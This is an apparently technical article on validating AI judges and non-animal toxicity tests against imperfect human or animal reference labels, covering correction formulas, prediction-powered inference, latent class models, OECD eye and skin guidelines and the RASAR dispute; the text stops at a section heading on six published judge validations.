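The argument for widening the margin is that people legitimately disagree about subjective questions, so a judge shouldn't fail for adding slightly to a large amount of disagreement. But careless work and vague instructions also lower alpha, and its value doesn't show which cause is responsible. If an evaluator rewrote a confusing guideline and raised human alpha from 0.2 to 0.6, the judge's margin would halve from 0.08 to 0.04. The judge might then fail a test it would have passed under the confusing guideline.

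The size of this effect is easier to see in terms of accuracy. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions that have right answers, both answers are equally common, and everyone makes independent errors. In this case, a rater's lead in the Alt-Test is simply the difference between human–human and judge–human agreement. The last three columns show how accurate a judge must be to fall within each margin, and so to pass if there are enough items:

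| Human alpha | Accuracy of one person | AltRA-Test | Alt-Test, margin 0.1 | Judge keeps 90% of human alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 95.0% | 93.4% | 83.9% | 90.5% |
| 0.49 | 85.0% | 79.5% | 70.7% | 81.5% |
| 0.25 | 75.0% | 63.8% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| 0.20 | 72.4% | 58.9% | 50.0% | 70.1% |

The AltRA-Test becomes much more lenient as labels get worse. When people are right 95% of the time, it accepts a judge at most 1.6 points less accurate than they are. When human alpha is at the recommended floor of 0.20, it accepts one more than 13 points less accurate. The Alt-Test, which uses a fixed margin, has the same problem and is more lenient throughout here. With a margin of 0.1 and enough data, it would accept a coin toss if human alpha were below 0.20. With the margin of 0.2 suggested for experts, it would do so below 0.40. This supports the advice to shrink the margin when agreement is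 low.

One way to shrink the margin is to require the judge's alpha with people to be at least a fixed share of their alpha with each other, such as 90%. The last column shows that the judge's accuracy then stays within a few points of a person's at every level of agreement. However, the margin becomes very small when people barely agree, so even a good judge would need a great many items to pass. That seems right when the labels contain so little information, and it gives the evaluator a reason to improve them before testing the judge.

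The margin should also depend on how much harm the judge's extra errors would do, which human agreement can't measure. Toxicologists face a similar choice when they set minimum performance values for new tests. The AI judge's evaluator can at least fix the margin before seeing any labels, and publish the human raters' alpha next to the test result so readers can tell how demanding the test was.

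## Correcting judge results and estimating accuracy without trusted labels

A judge that passes a replacement test still makes mistakes, and these mistakes distort any success rate calculated from its verdicts. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If one chatbot is right 80% of the time and another is right 50% of the time, the judge will accept 78% of the first chatbot's answers and 60% of the second's, shrinking the real difference of 30 percentage points to 18.

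Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the first chatbot, this gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 80%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to AI judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a small calibration set of items that have both a human label and a judge's verdict. They then calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the calibration set and the set being evaluated. They tested this on win rates from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Their 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95–99% of trials, depending on the model.

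### What the correction costs

The formula's denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies chance errors in the calibration set, so calibrating the judge can take more human labels than the judge saves.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this trade-off. For the judge above, whose J is 0.6, calibration would take about 1.9 times as many human labels as directly grading a sample of the first chatbot's answers, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. When Choi and colleagues had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, calibration needed fewer labels than direct grading in only 6 of 56 pairings, and it never did on questions with images. Lee and colleagues found no such advantage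 for any of seven judges on Chatbot Arena.

Reusing one calibration set for many chatbots would reduce the labeling needed, but a judge's error rates can depend on which chatbot's answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. Mistral's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one biology comparison, using a shared calibration set led to a confident estimate that the better of the two models was worse.

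### Other ways to use a few human labels

Some evaluators only need to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit into the rate at which the judge would flag answers from a system that fails exactly that often. It then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates, which keeps the risk of approving an unsafe system below a chosen level. The guarantee assumes the human labels are correct.

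Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the data most likely. With few human labels, these estimates can be implausible, so the method keeps each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. The method assumes that the labels come from an "oracle", such as an expert who is always right.

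Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average score without modelling its error rates. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average score on all the items and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores (human minus judge) on the labelled ones. If the judge accepts 78% of answers overall, and accepts 3 points more than the humans do on the labelled sample, the estimate is 75%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. But *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) specifies that the labels must be the true outcomes and the labelled items must be representative of the rest.

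A tuned version of PPI relies less on the judge when the judge's verdicts are uninformative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between predictions and true labels. For the example judge and the first chatbot, $R^2$ is 34%, so PPI would save labels where the error-rate correction wastes them. The saving isn't guaranteed in small samples. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Mani, Xu and colleagues prove that the tuned version does better than human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds a level that depends on the number of labels.

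### When the raters are wrong 15% of the time

Suppose human raters label 2,000 answers to calibrate the judge, and half of the answers are correct. The raters are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent of the judge's.

They mark 1,000 answers as right, of which 850 really are. The judge accepts 765 of those and 45 of the 150 wrong ones, 810 in all, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.81. Of the 1,000 answers they mark as wrong, the judge rejects 610, so its specificity appears to be 0.61. The corrected score for the first chatbot is then

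$$\frac{0.78+0.61-1}{0.81+0.61-1} = \frac{0.39}{0.42} = 93\%$$

The correction moved the score from 78% to 93%, but the true value is 80%. The calibration counted the raters' mistakes as the judge's, so the formula corrects for errors the judge never made. More labels would only narrow the interval around 93%.

A better judge wouldn't help either. With this calibration set, the judge's error rates cancel out and the corrected score is (true rate − 0.15)/0.7 for any judge. A chatbot that was right 85% of the time would get a corrected score of 100%, and a more accurate one would score above 100%.

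The direction of the error depends on the calibration set. If people had instead labelled a random sample of the first chatbot's own answers, of which 80% are right, the judge's sensitivity and specificity would appear to be 0.87 and 0.45. The corrected score would be 71%, which is the share of the chatbot's answers that these raters would mark as right. The table shows the expected estimates for this chatbot from both methods:

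| Method and labels | Calibration set 50% right | Calibration set 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction, perfect labels | 80% | 80% |
| Error-rate correction, 85% accurate raters | 93% | 71% |
| PPI, perfect labels | 68% | 80% |
| PPI, 85% accurate raters | 68% | 71% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction to PPI because it still works when the calibration set has a different success rate from the test set, as in the first row. The second row shows that this advantage depends on accurate labels. Even if a judge's real error rates are the same in both sets, its error rates measured against fallible raters change with the success rate.

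If raters label a random sample of the items under evaluation, PPI can estimate what they would say about all the items without any assumptions about the raters. This is useful when their opinion is the target, as it often is for preferences. If there is a right answer, the estimate includes the raters' bias. The raters' errors also reduce the saving in labels, here from 34% to about 13%.

The consequences for a safety test could be serious. Suppose a regulator allows a failure rate of 10%. With accurate labels, the example judge would flag 16% of answers from a system at that limit, so 16% would be the threshold for passing. With the half-right calibration set and the 85% accurate raters, the test of Feng and colleagues would set the threshold at about 23%, which corresponds to a real failure rate of 22%. With enough data, it would approve systems with twice the permitted failures. The constrained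 method has a similar problem. With 200 labels for the first chatbot, its interval for the judge's specificity would typically be about 0.38 to 0.53, well below the true value of 0.7.

Choi and colleagues show how to correct the estimates if the raters' error rates are known. In the example, the raters mark 71% of the chatbot's answers as right, and applying the same correction to that figure gives (0.71 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.85 − 1), or 80%. Correcting the judge's sensitivity and specificity also requires that its errors be independent of the raters'. The raters' error rates can be estimated from a source such as adjudicated labels, but not from a single label per item, because the raters would also mark 71% as right if they made no errors and the chatbot were right 71% of the time.

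### Inferring the truth from several imperfect raters

With several raters per item, latent class models can estimate everyone's error rates without trusting any one of them. They treat the right label as unknown and look for the combination of right labels and error rates that best explains the observed labels. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. A computer can fit it as follows:

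1. Start with a guess at each item's label, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For yes-or-no labels, three raters are enough to estimate accuracy without trusted labels. The seven unknowns are the share of items whose true label is yes and two error rates for each rater. Three raters can produce eight patterns of labels, and since the shares of the patterns add up to 100%, seven of those shares are independent.

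Two raters produce only four patterns of labels, or three independent data points, for five unknowns. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that adding a second population with a different share of positives solves this problem. The two populations together give six data points for six unknowns (two shares and four error rates). *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study of tests for a tapeworm, gives their general condition, which is that the number of populations must be at least $R/(2^{R-1}-1)$, where $R$ is the number of tests.

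Here are the expected counts for the example judge and one of the 85% accurate raters, with 1,000 answers from each chatbot:

| | Both accept | Only the judge accepts | Only the rater accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that is right 80% of the time | 621 | 159 | 89 | 131 |
| Chatbot that is right 50% of the time | 405 | 195 | 95 | 305 |

If both labellers do better than chance, only one set of values fits these eight numbers: success rates of 80% and 50%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for the judge, and 0.85 on both measures for the rater. These values are all correct, although the standard correction gave wrong results with the same labels.

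This requires each labeller's error rates to be the same for both chatbots, which Fiedler's biology results contradict for AI judges. It also requires the two labellers to err independently. In medicine, how two tests work can show that independence is unlikely. *Comparison of Serological and Molecular Assays for Bartonella Species in Dogs* compares four tests for a bacterial infection, and warns against assuming independence between the two that detect antibodies or between the two that target the same genes.

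### Why shared errors defeat these models

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. Of these, 800 are right, 100 are obviously wrong, and 100 are wrong but so fluent that they look right. Three judges each accept 95% of the answers that look right and reject 95% of those that look wrong.

A latent class model will estimate that the chatbot is right 90% of the time and that each judge is 95% accurate, when the true figures are 80% and 86%. The model's classes correspond to whether an answer looks right, because that is what explains the judges' verdicts. The model fits the data perfectly, so no test of fit can reveal the problem.

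AI judges do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers' model families 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, using the majority label of 100 people as the reference. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

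where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different developers helped little, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

Some of these errors may be defensible, because people often disagree about ChaosNLI pairs. But the correlation was even higher, at 0.44, on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the benchmark specifies which is better. Kohli also estimates that people are about twice as independent as the models. That comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of them make becomes the reference label and isn't counted as an error.

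The Dawid–Skene model couldn't correct the shared errors. It labelled 70.7% of the sentence pairs correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On three other datasets, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the majority vote's.

### Modelling the correlation

Asking the same judge several times is even less informative. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers matched a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgments were only as informative as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

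They then fitted a latent class model that assumed independence, so it could not distinguish a judge that makes the same mistake ten times from one that is reliably right. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, it underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections, each as a rate), typically by 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

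Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments. On the balanced dataset, the new intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 cases. They reflected the uncertainty better, but their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, too wide to reveal much about the judge. The model also requires a judge that distinguishes right from wrong answers fairly well. When J was below 0.2, the estimated share of right answers was off by 34 percentage points on average.

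*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses a weaker assumption than Dawid and Skene. Three or more models may share sources of error, as long as measured features of the text account for them. For example, if long texts confuse every model, the models' errors need only be independent among texts of similar length. With more than three models, researchers can partly test this assumption.

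This helps if the judges can still tell correct items from incorrect ones with the same features. In the example of the fluent answers, they can't, because they accept 95% of fluent answers whether they are right or wrong. Even if researchers measured fluency perfectly, the verdicts on those answers would contain no information about which were right.

### Could toxicologists use latent class models?

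Medical researchers often lack a trusted test. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of malaria, where the usual reference is an expert with a microscope, and the expert's accuracy is generally unknown. Toxicologists have the same problem with animal tests, but published latent class studies of toxicity tests are hard to find.

The skin allergy data show some of the obstacles. Casati and colleagues report both an LLNA class and a human class for 56 chemicals. This amounts to two tests on one population, which gives three data points for five unknowns.

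Splitting the chemicals into fat-soluble ones and others would provide six data points. But the Hui–Walter model would then assume that the LLNA has the same specificity in both groups, and Natsch and colleagues found evidence that it doesn't.

Adding a laboratory method as a third test seems more promising, because these methods measure other steps toward an allergy, such as whether a chemical binds to proteins. Their errors may be less alike than those of two language models. However, two methods that both respond to a chemical's reactivity could still miss the same chemicals. With so few harmless chemicals in the set, any estimate of specificity would also be very imprecise.

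### Limits that need no assumption about independence

Reliability statistics from a single run of a judge can't replace trusted labels either. Zhu tested two that seem to measure how often a judge's pass-or-fail decisions are right. For error-free decisions, one ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85, because both also depend on the answers and the checklist.

An evaluator who can't justify assuming that raters' errors are independent can still calculate a range for the true success rate. Egami and Shin describe work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) that does this for panels of language models. The method allows any pattern of shared errors but requires outside information, such as limits on each model's accuracy. In the simplest case, if raters mark 71% of answers as right and are wrong on at most 15% of items, the true success rate is between 56% and 86%.

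Without outside information, only disagreement between the judge and the rater proves that one of them made an error. In the Hui–Walter example, they disagree on 248 of the first chatbot's 1,000 answers. If each answer is either right or wrong, either the judge or the rater is mistaken about each of those 248, so at least one of them has an error rate of 12.4% or more.

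## Case histories: methods judged against unreliable animal data

Regulators often have to accept or reject a new method before anyone knows how accurate its reference data are. Toxicologists have handled this problem in different ways for eye damage, skin allergy and hormone activity. The RASAR software led to a public dispute about what it means to outperform an animal test.

### Eye damage: a minimum score for each class

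The defined approaches in OECD's *Test No. 467* for liquids, solids and surfactants (soap-like substances) work by elimination. In one approach for liquids, the laboratory first looks up a few physical properties and classifies some liquids as No Category, such as those that barely dissolve in water. It then applies the remaining liquids to cornea-like human tissue, and those that leave more than 60% of the tissue alive are also No Category. It applies the rest to a cow's cornea, and those that turn the cornea cloudy enough are Category 1. Any liquids still unclassified are Category 2, so no test in the sequence identifies mild irritation directly.

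An OECD expert group agreed on these limits for how such an approach may classify chemicals:

| Class in rabbits | Predicted Category 1 | Predicted Category 2 | Predicted No Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | at least 75% | at most 25% | at most 5% |
| Category 2 | at most 30% | at least 50% | at most 30% |
| No Category | at most 5% | at most 30% | at least 70% |

The variability of the Draize test influenced these numbers, but no published calculation links the two. According to the OECD's supporting document, Cosmetics Europe proposed target values that took the variability into account, and the expert group reached a consensus after discussion. The evidence on variability was thin, since only 24 liquids had usable repeat studies. Of the six liquids with a Category 1 result, one also had a Category 2 result. Of the four whose most severe result was Category 2, three also had a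 No Category result. The other 14 were No Category both times.

According to the same document, mild and moderate irritants get the same class on a repeat test less than half the time, so variability may explain the low minimum for Category 2. It can't explain why the minimum for No Category is lower than the minimum for Category 1, because No Category results are the most repeatable. The expert group was probably more willing to accept false alarms than missed injuries.

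A second Draize test would probably fail these criteria on an unselected set of irritants, judging by the registration data on repeat studies. Of the chemicals first classed as Category 1, it would put only 73% there again and move 10% to No Category, twice the permitted share. Of those first classed as 2A, it would put only 36% in Category 2 again. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rabbit test, because the chemicals used to score the new methods exclude those with conflicting studies.

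Later figures are not much clearer. OECD's *Supporting Document on Defined Approach for Surfactants for Serious Eye Damage* (2025) pools repeat studies of liquids, solids and surfactants, and reports consistent results for 65% of chemicals with a Category 1 study, 33% with a Category 2 study and 89% with a No Category study. A chemical with one Category 1 and one Category 2 result counts against both classes, so all three percentages seem to come from eight conflicts among 40 chemicals. The separate counts for the three kinds of substance imply consistent results for 14 of 16 Category 1 chemicals, or 88% rather than 65%.

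### How the eye approaches scored

The OECD adopted approaches for liquids in 2022, for solids in 2024 and for surfactants in 2025. The scores below for liquids and solids come from OECD's *Draft Updated TG 467* (2023), and the last column comes from the supporting documents. EpiOcular and SkinEthic are brands of cornea-like tissue.

| Approach | Chemicals | Category 1 right (minimum 75%) | Category 2 right (minimum 50%) | No Category right (minimum 70%) | Category 2 called Category 1 (maximum 30%) |
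|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquids, with EpiOcular | 94 | 76.5% | 59.1% | 70.5% | 27.3% |
| Liquids, with SkinEthic | 86 | 76.5% | 68.7% | 79.7% | 30.4% |
| Liquids, with a cell test | 164 | 81.2% | 56.3% | 85.3% | 30.2% |
| Solids | 109 | 77.4% | 52.3% | 70.0% | 29.5% |
| Surfactants | 50 | 91.3% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 30.0% |

Every approach reached the minimums, though the one for solids met the last of them exactly. Two approaches for liquids were slightly over the 30% cap. The surfactant approach exceeded a different cap, of 5%, because it put one of 17 harmless surfactants (5.9%) in Category 1. With only 17 chemicals, a 5% cap allows no errors, so it was reasonable not to reject the approach for this, but it means the experts treated the caps as guides rather than strict rules.

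The same small numbers make the passing results uncertain. Both tissue-based approaches for liquids were right on 13 of 17 Category 1 chemicals, and one more error would have put them below 75%. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 17 runs from about 53% to 90%. The draft guideline states that the figures for Categories 1 and 2 are less certain, and that there were too few suitable Draize results to add more chemicals. The 50 entries in the surfactant set represent only 33 substances, several of which were tested at more than one dilution.

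One cap was hard to check for liquids. In the EpiOcular approach, 40 of the 55 No Category liquids had no result from the cow cornea test, so nobody knew how many of the false alarms would end up in Category 1. OECD relied on other data, in which this test put none of 22 No Category liquids in Category 1. Those data are more reassuring than the small sample suggests, because fewer than a third of No Category liquids get as far as this test. Even if the test put 13% of those in Category 1, about the highest plausible rate given 0 of 22, only about 4% of all No Category liquids would be misclassified as Category 1, provided that the liquids reaching the test are no more likely than the others to cloud a cornea.

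The reported scores may also be a little too high, because they include the chemicals that the developers used to build the approaches. For solids, that was 71 of the 109. For liquids, OECD combined these chemicals with the rest because the scores were similar in both groups. The developers also tried other combinations of tests, which failed the criteria, including a version of the solids approach that used EpiOcular tissue instead of SkinEthic. Trying several combinations and keeping the ones that pass gives a method extra chances to pass by luck, just as trying several prompts does for an AI judge.

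A user can't tell from these percentages how far to trust a particular prediction, but OECD's *Supporting Document for Evaluation and Review of Draft Guideline* gives enough detail to work this out for solids. The approach put about 33 solids in Category 2. Only nine were Category 2 in rabbits, while 17 were No Category and seven were Category 1. A Category 2 prediction therefore matched the rabbit result 28% of the time in this set, even though the approach recognised 52% of the solids that were Category 2 in rabbits. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the rabbit data, since Category 2 is the least repeatable class, but a manufacturer who gets a Category 2 result for a solid should know how weak it is.

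### Skin allergy: comparing the new method and the old one with people

The first edition of Guideline 497, adopted in 2021, contained three defined approaches. The simplest, called "2 out of 3", uses up to three laboratory tests. The DPRA checks whether a chemical binds to protein fragments, KeratinoSens checks whether it activates a stress response in skin cells, and h-CLAT checks whether it activates immune cells. If two tests agree, their shared result is the prediction.

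The other two approaches are versions of an "integrated testing strategy". Both convert the results of the DPRA, h-CLAT and a computer prediction into points. A chemical that scores 2 or more out of 7 is classed as a sensitiser, and one that scores 6 or 7 is classed as a strong sensitiser. The versions differ only in the software they use.

The evaluators compared these approaches with the LLNA, and then compared both the approaches and the LLNA with human patch tests. The figures from Casati and colleagues for two of the approaches and the mouse test are:

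| Method | Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 3 | LLNA | 82% | 85% | 84% |
| Integrated strategy, version 2 | LLNA | 93% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 out of 3 | Human | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Integrated strategy, version 2 | Human | 94% | 44% | 69% |
| LLNA | Human | 94% | 22% | 58% |

The case for adoption rested largely on the lower half of this table. Judged only by agreement with the LLNA, the defined approaches would have seemed to miss up to a fifth of sensitisers and raise many false alarms. Against human data, all of them did at least as well as the LLNA, the test they were meant to replace. They also predicted potency better, with a balanced accuracy of 72–73% compared with 64% for the LLNA.

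But the human reference contained only 11 non-sensitisers, and the LLNA's specificity rests on just nine of them. Changing the classification of one of those nine shifts the LLNA's balanced accuracy by more than five points. If it had classified two more correctly, its balanced accuracy would have been 69% instead of 58%, equal to that of the weakest defined approach. The 88% specificity of "2 out of 3" would correspond to seven out of eight chemicals. These results support any ranking of the defined approaches much less strongly than the claim that these approaches are no worse than the mouse test.

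The two approaches scored almost the same against the LLNA but 19 points apart against human data. Errors shared with the LLNA could explain part of this difference. OECD notes that, when judged against the LLNA, the computer tools lost far less sensitivity on fat-soluble chemicals than the laboratory tests did, and suggests that this is because the tools were trained on LLNA and guinea pig data. The LLNA seems to raise false alarms on these chemicals, and software that has learned those false alarms will score well against the LLNA and badly against human data. Chance could also explain the difference, since each comparison included only eight or nine harmless chemicals.

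### Borderline ranges

Each laboratory test turns a measurement into a yes or a no at a cutoff, so a result close to the cutoff could easily change if the laboratory repeated the test. To deal with this, a group from Germany, Switzerland and industry used data from the tests' validation studies to calculate a range around each cutoff in which the answer is uncertain:

| Test | Measurement | Cutoff | Borderline range |
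|---|---|---|---|
| DPRA | Average loss of two protein fragments | 6.38% | 4.95–8.32% |
| KeratinoSens | Gene activity relative to untreated cells | 1.5 | 1.35–1.67 |
| h-CLAT | CD86, a marker on immune cells (untreated = 100) | 150 | 122–184 |
| h-CLAT | CD54, another marker (untreated = 100) | 200 | 157–255 |

Each range extends above and below its cutoff by roughly the same factor, about 1.1 for KeratinoSens and 1.3 for the DPRA, so a DPRA result has to be further from its cutoff to count as clear.

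By default, "2 out of 3" gives a prediction only if two tests agree and neither result is borderline. Suppose a chemical removes 7% of the protein fragments in the DPRA, doubles gene activity in KeratinoSens and is clearly negative in h-CLAT. The DPRA result is borderline, which leaves one clear positive and one clear negative, so the prediction is inconclusive. A simple vote would classify the chemical as a sensitiser by two to one. The guideline also allows a more cautious option that counts borderline positives as positive, which would give the same result as the simple vote here.

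OECD found that using the ranges reduced false negatives and raised false positives only slightly, but made up to 17% of results inconclusive. The published scores leave those results out. A method that was right on 84% of the chemicals it classified and had to guess on the remaining 17% would be right on about 78% overall. An inconclusive result is still useful, since the user can look for more evidence instead of guessing. But leaving these results out makes the comparison with the LLNA uneven, because the mouse test had to give a yes or no for every chemical in the set.

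The group also concluded that LLNA classifications are highly reproducible once poor studies are excluded, and that classifications based on human data repeat 90–100% of the time. It described both conclusions as preliminary because few chemicals had several tests. It attributed conflicting results to borderline chemicals or to experts overruling the standard rules. That may be correct, but the explanation is partly circular, because conflict between studies is one of the main signs that a chemical is borderline.

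### What has changed in Guideline 497

The skin guideline has expanded since these evaluations. ICAPO (2025), which represents animal protection groups at the OECD, lists updates to both the skin and eye guidelines among 56 released on 25 June 2025. According to NIEHS, a US government research institute, the new skin guideline allows more types of laboratory test in the existing approaches and adds SARA-ICE, a model that gives a number instead of a class.

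That number is a "point of departure", a dose that safety assessors use to calculate how much exposure to a chemical is safe for people. OECD's *Second commenting round on the draft Updated Test Guideline 497* (2025) dealt with a second method of this kind, based on regression, and ran until January 2026. The OECD adopted the method later in 2026.

A continuous prediction avoids some of the trouble with cutoffs, since two similar potency estimates no longer get opposite answers for falling on either side of a line. But someone still has to compare the predicted doses with mouse or human results, so the problem of the reference remains. For yes-or-no classification, the OECD maintains in its current summary of *Guideline No. 497* that the approaches are at least as informative as the LLNA. In the supporting document of July 2026, this claim is still based on the same reference chemicals.

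### Hormone activity: a reference built from studies that agree

The US EPA wanted a faster way to find chemicals that act like oestrogen. *Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model* (Browne, Judson and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that combines 18 automated laboratory tests. The tests detect different steps in the response to oestrogen and use different technologies, so a chemical that only interferes with one technology will produce a different pattern of results from one that acts on the receptor. The model scores each chemical from 0 (no activity) to 1 (the activity of the natural hormone).

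The animal reference was the uterotrophic test, whose results often conflicted. Kleinstreuer and colleagues found 70 chemicals with at least two studies that followed the guideline closely. For 18 of them (26%), some studies were positive and others negative. The evaluators therefore built their animal reference from 43 chemicals on which at least two independent studies supported the same answer. The model was right on 86% of these, and on 93% of another 40 chemicals whose activity was known from laboratory tests.

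The model did about as well as another animal study would have. The 12-point gap between its 86% and the 74% of chemicals whose uterotrophic results were consistent is misleading, because a reference built from agreeing studies contains fewer errors than a single study. If the studies behave like the 85% accurate raters in the earlier examples, who also agree about 74% of the time, two studies that agree are right about 97% of the time. A further study would match such a reference on about 82% of chemicals. The real figure is probably a little higher, because some of the 70 chemicals had many studies and so more chances of a conflict.

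In 2015 the EPA began to accept the model's results for 1,812 chemicals in place of three screening tests, including the uterotrophic test. The weak point is that the reference left out chemicals with conflicting animal results. Many of these conflicts came from differences in study design, especially between injecting a chemical and giving it by mouth. A swallowed chemical passes through the liver, which can inactivate it or turn it into something more active. Most laboratory cells break down chemicals much less than a liver does, so the model is most likely to be wrong about chemicals that the liver changes, and the reference contains few of them.

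### RASAR: software that scored higher than repeat animal tests

Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018) made a bolder claim in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR) Outperforming Animal Test Reproducibility*. RASAR automates read-across, which predicts a chemical's hazards from results for similar chemicals, on a very large scale. It finds each chemical's neighbours, those with similar structural features, and learns how their known hazards relate to the hazard being predicted. The more powerful version also uses the neighbours' other hazards and properties.

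The reference consisted largely of hazard data that companies had submitted to the European Chemicals Agency. The researchers hid the labels of one group of chemicals, predicted them from the rest and repeated this with other groups. Their predictions had an average balanced accuracy of 87%, compared with 81% for a repeat animal test. Nobody had set a minimum score in advance, so the repeat test served as the benchmark.

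Alves, Borba and colleagues (2019) rejected the claim in a letter titled *Oy Vey!*, criticising the quality of the data and how the researchers had built and tested the models. Luechtefeld, Marsh and Hartung (2019) replied in *Missing the Difference Between Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in RASAR Versus Traditional QSAR* that the critics were judging a different kind of method by the standards of older structure-based models, which rely on small, carefully checked datasets.

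The reply has a point about random error, since a large training set can average much of it out. But a large training set doesn't correct errors that many records share or errors in the labels used for testing. These errors matter most when the claim is that software has outperformed an animal test.

### When a score above the repeat rate is a warning

There is nothing impossible about 87%. The 81% balanced accuracy of repeat animal tests corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.62. If errors are independent, and the method finds about as many positives as the animal test does, its J against a single test can't exceed the square root of the J for a repeat test:

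$$J_{\text{method}} \le \sqrt{J_{\text{repeat}}} = \sqrt{0.62} = 0.79$$

That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 89%, the score of a method that always predicted the animal test's usual result. To legitimately reach its score of 87%, just below that, RASAR would need a balanced accuracy of about 97% against the usual result. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over several hazards, but 97% would be remarkable for software that works from chemical structure and data on other chemicals.

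A more ordinary explanation is that some of the labels depended on the same information the software used. In the earlier set of registration data, about a fifth of the Draize records were read-across, meaning they were inferred from results for similar chemicals. Software that predicts a chemical's hazard from its neighbours will easily reproduce such a label, whether or not it is correct. If a fifth of the test labels were read-across and the software matched all of them, it would need to score only about 84% on the rest to reach 87% overall.

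Classification rules can have a similar effect. Under the GHS, a chemical that corrodes skin also counts as seriously damaging to eyes, even if nobody has tested it on an eye. A model given the skin class of a chemical or its close neighbours could predict the eye label from this rule, and would then look more accurate than a rabbit test.

The repeat rate may also come from different chemicals than those used to score the method. Companies and regulators have more reason to retest a chemical if its first result was unclear, which would make animal tests look less repeatable than they are on the average chemical. Or the labels may summarise several studies, which raises the score of any method, including another animal test.

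A fair comparison would score the software and a repeat animal test on the same chemicals and against the same labels. It would leave out borrowed results and duplicate records, and keep each family of closely related chemicals entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so that the software never trained on near-copies of the chemicals it was tested on. If the software still scored higher, that would be good evidence that it predicts the animal test's usual result better than one more animal test does, but not that it predicts effects on people.

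Anyone who knows the repeat rate can check a surprising score by squaring the method's J, which should not exceed the J of a repeat animal test. RASAR's average J of 0.74 gives 0.55, which passes because it is below the repeat tests' 0.62. Its most accurate model had a balanced accuracy of about 95%, or a J of 0.90. The square is 0.81, so a repeat of that animal test would need a balanced accuracy of at least 90.5%. If the real figure is lower, the software's errors are probably correlated with errors in the labels.

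## Judges in use: published validations and checks that avoid disputed labels

An OECD expert group decides whether a new toxicity test is good enough, but the developers of an AI benchmark usually make that decision about their own judge. They tend to accept the judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Six validations from 2025 and 2026 show how much that result depends on which items people labelled and what the researchers compared.

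### Six judges and their human labels

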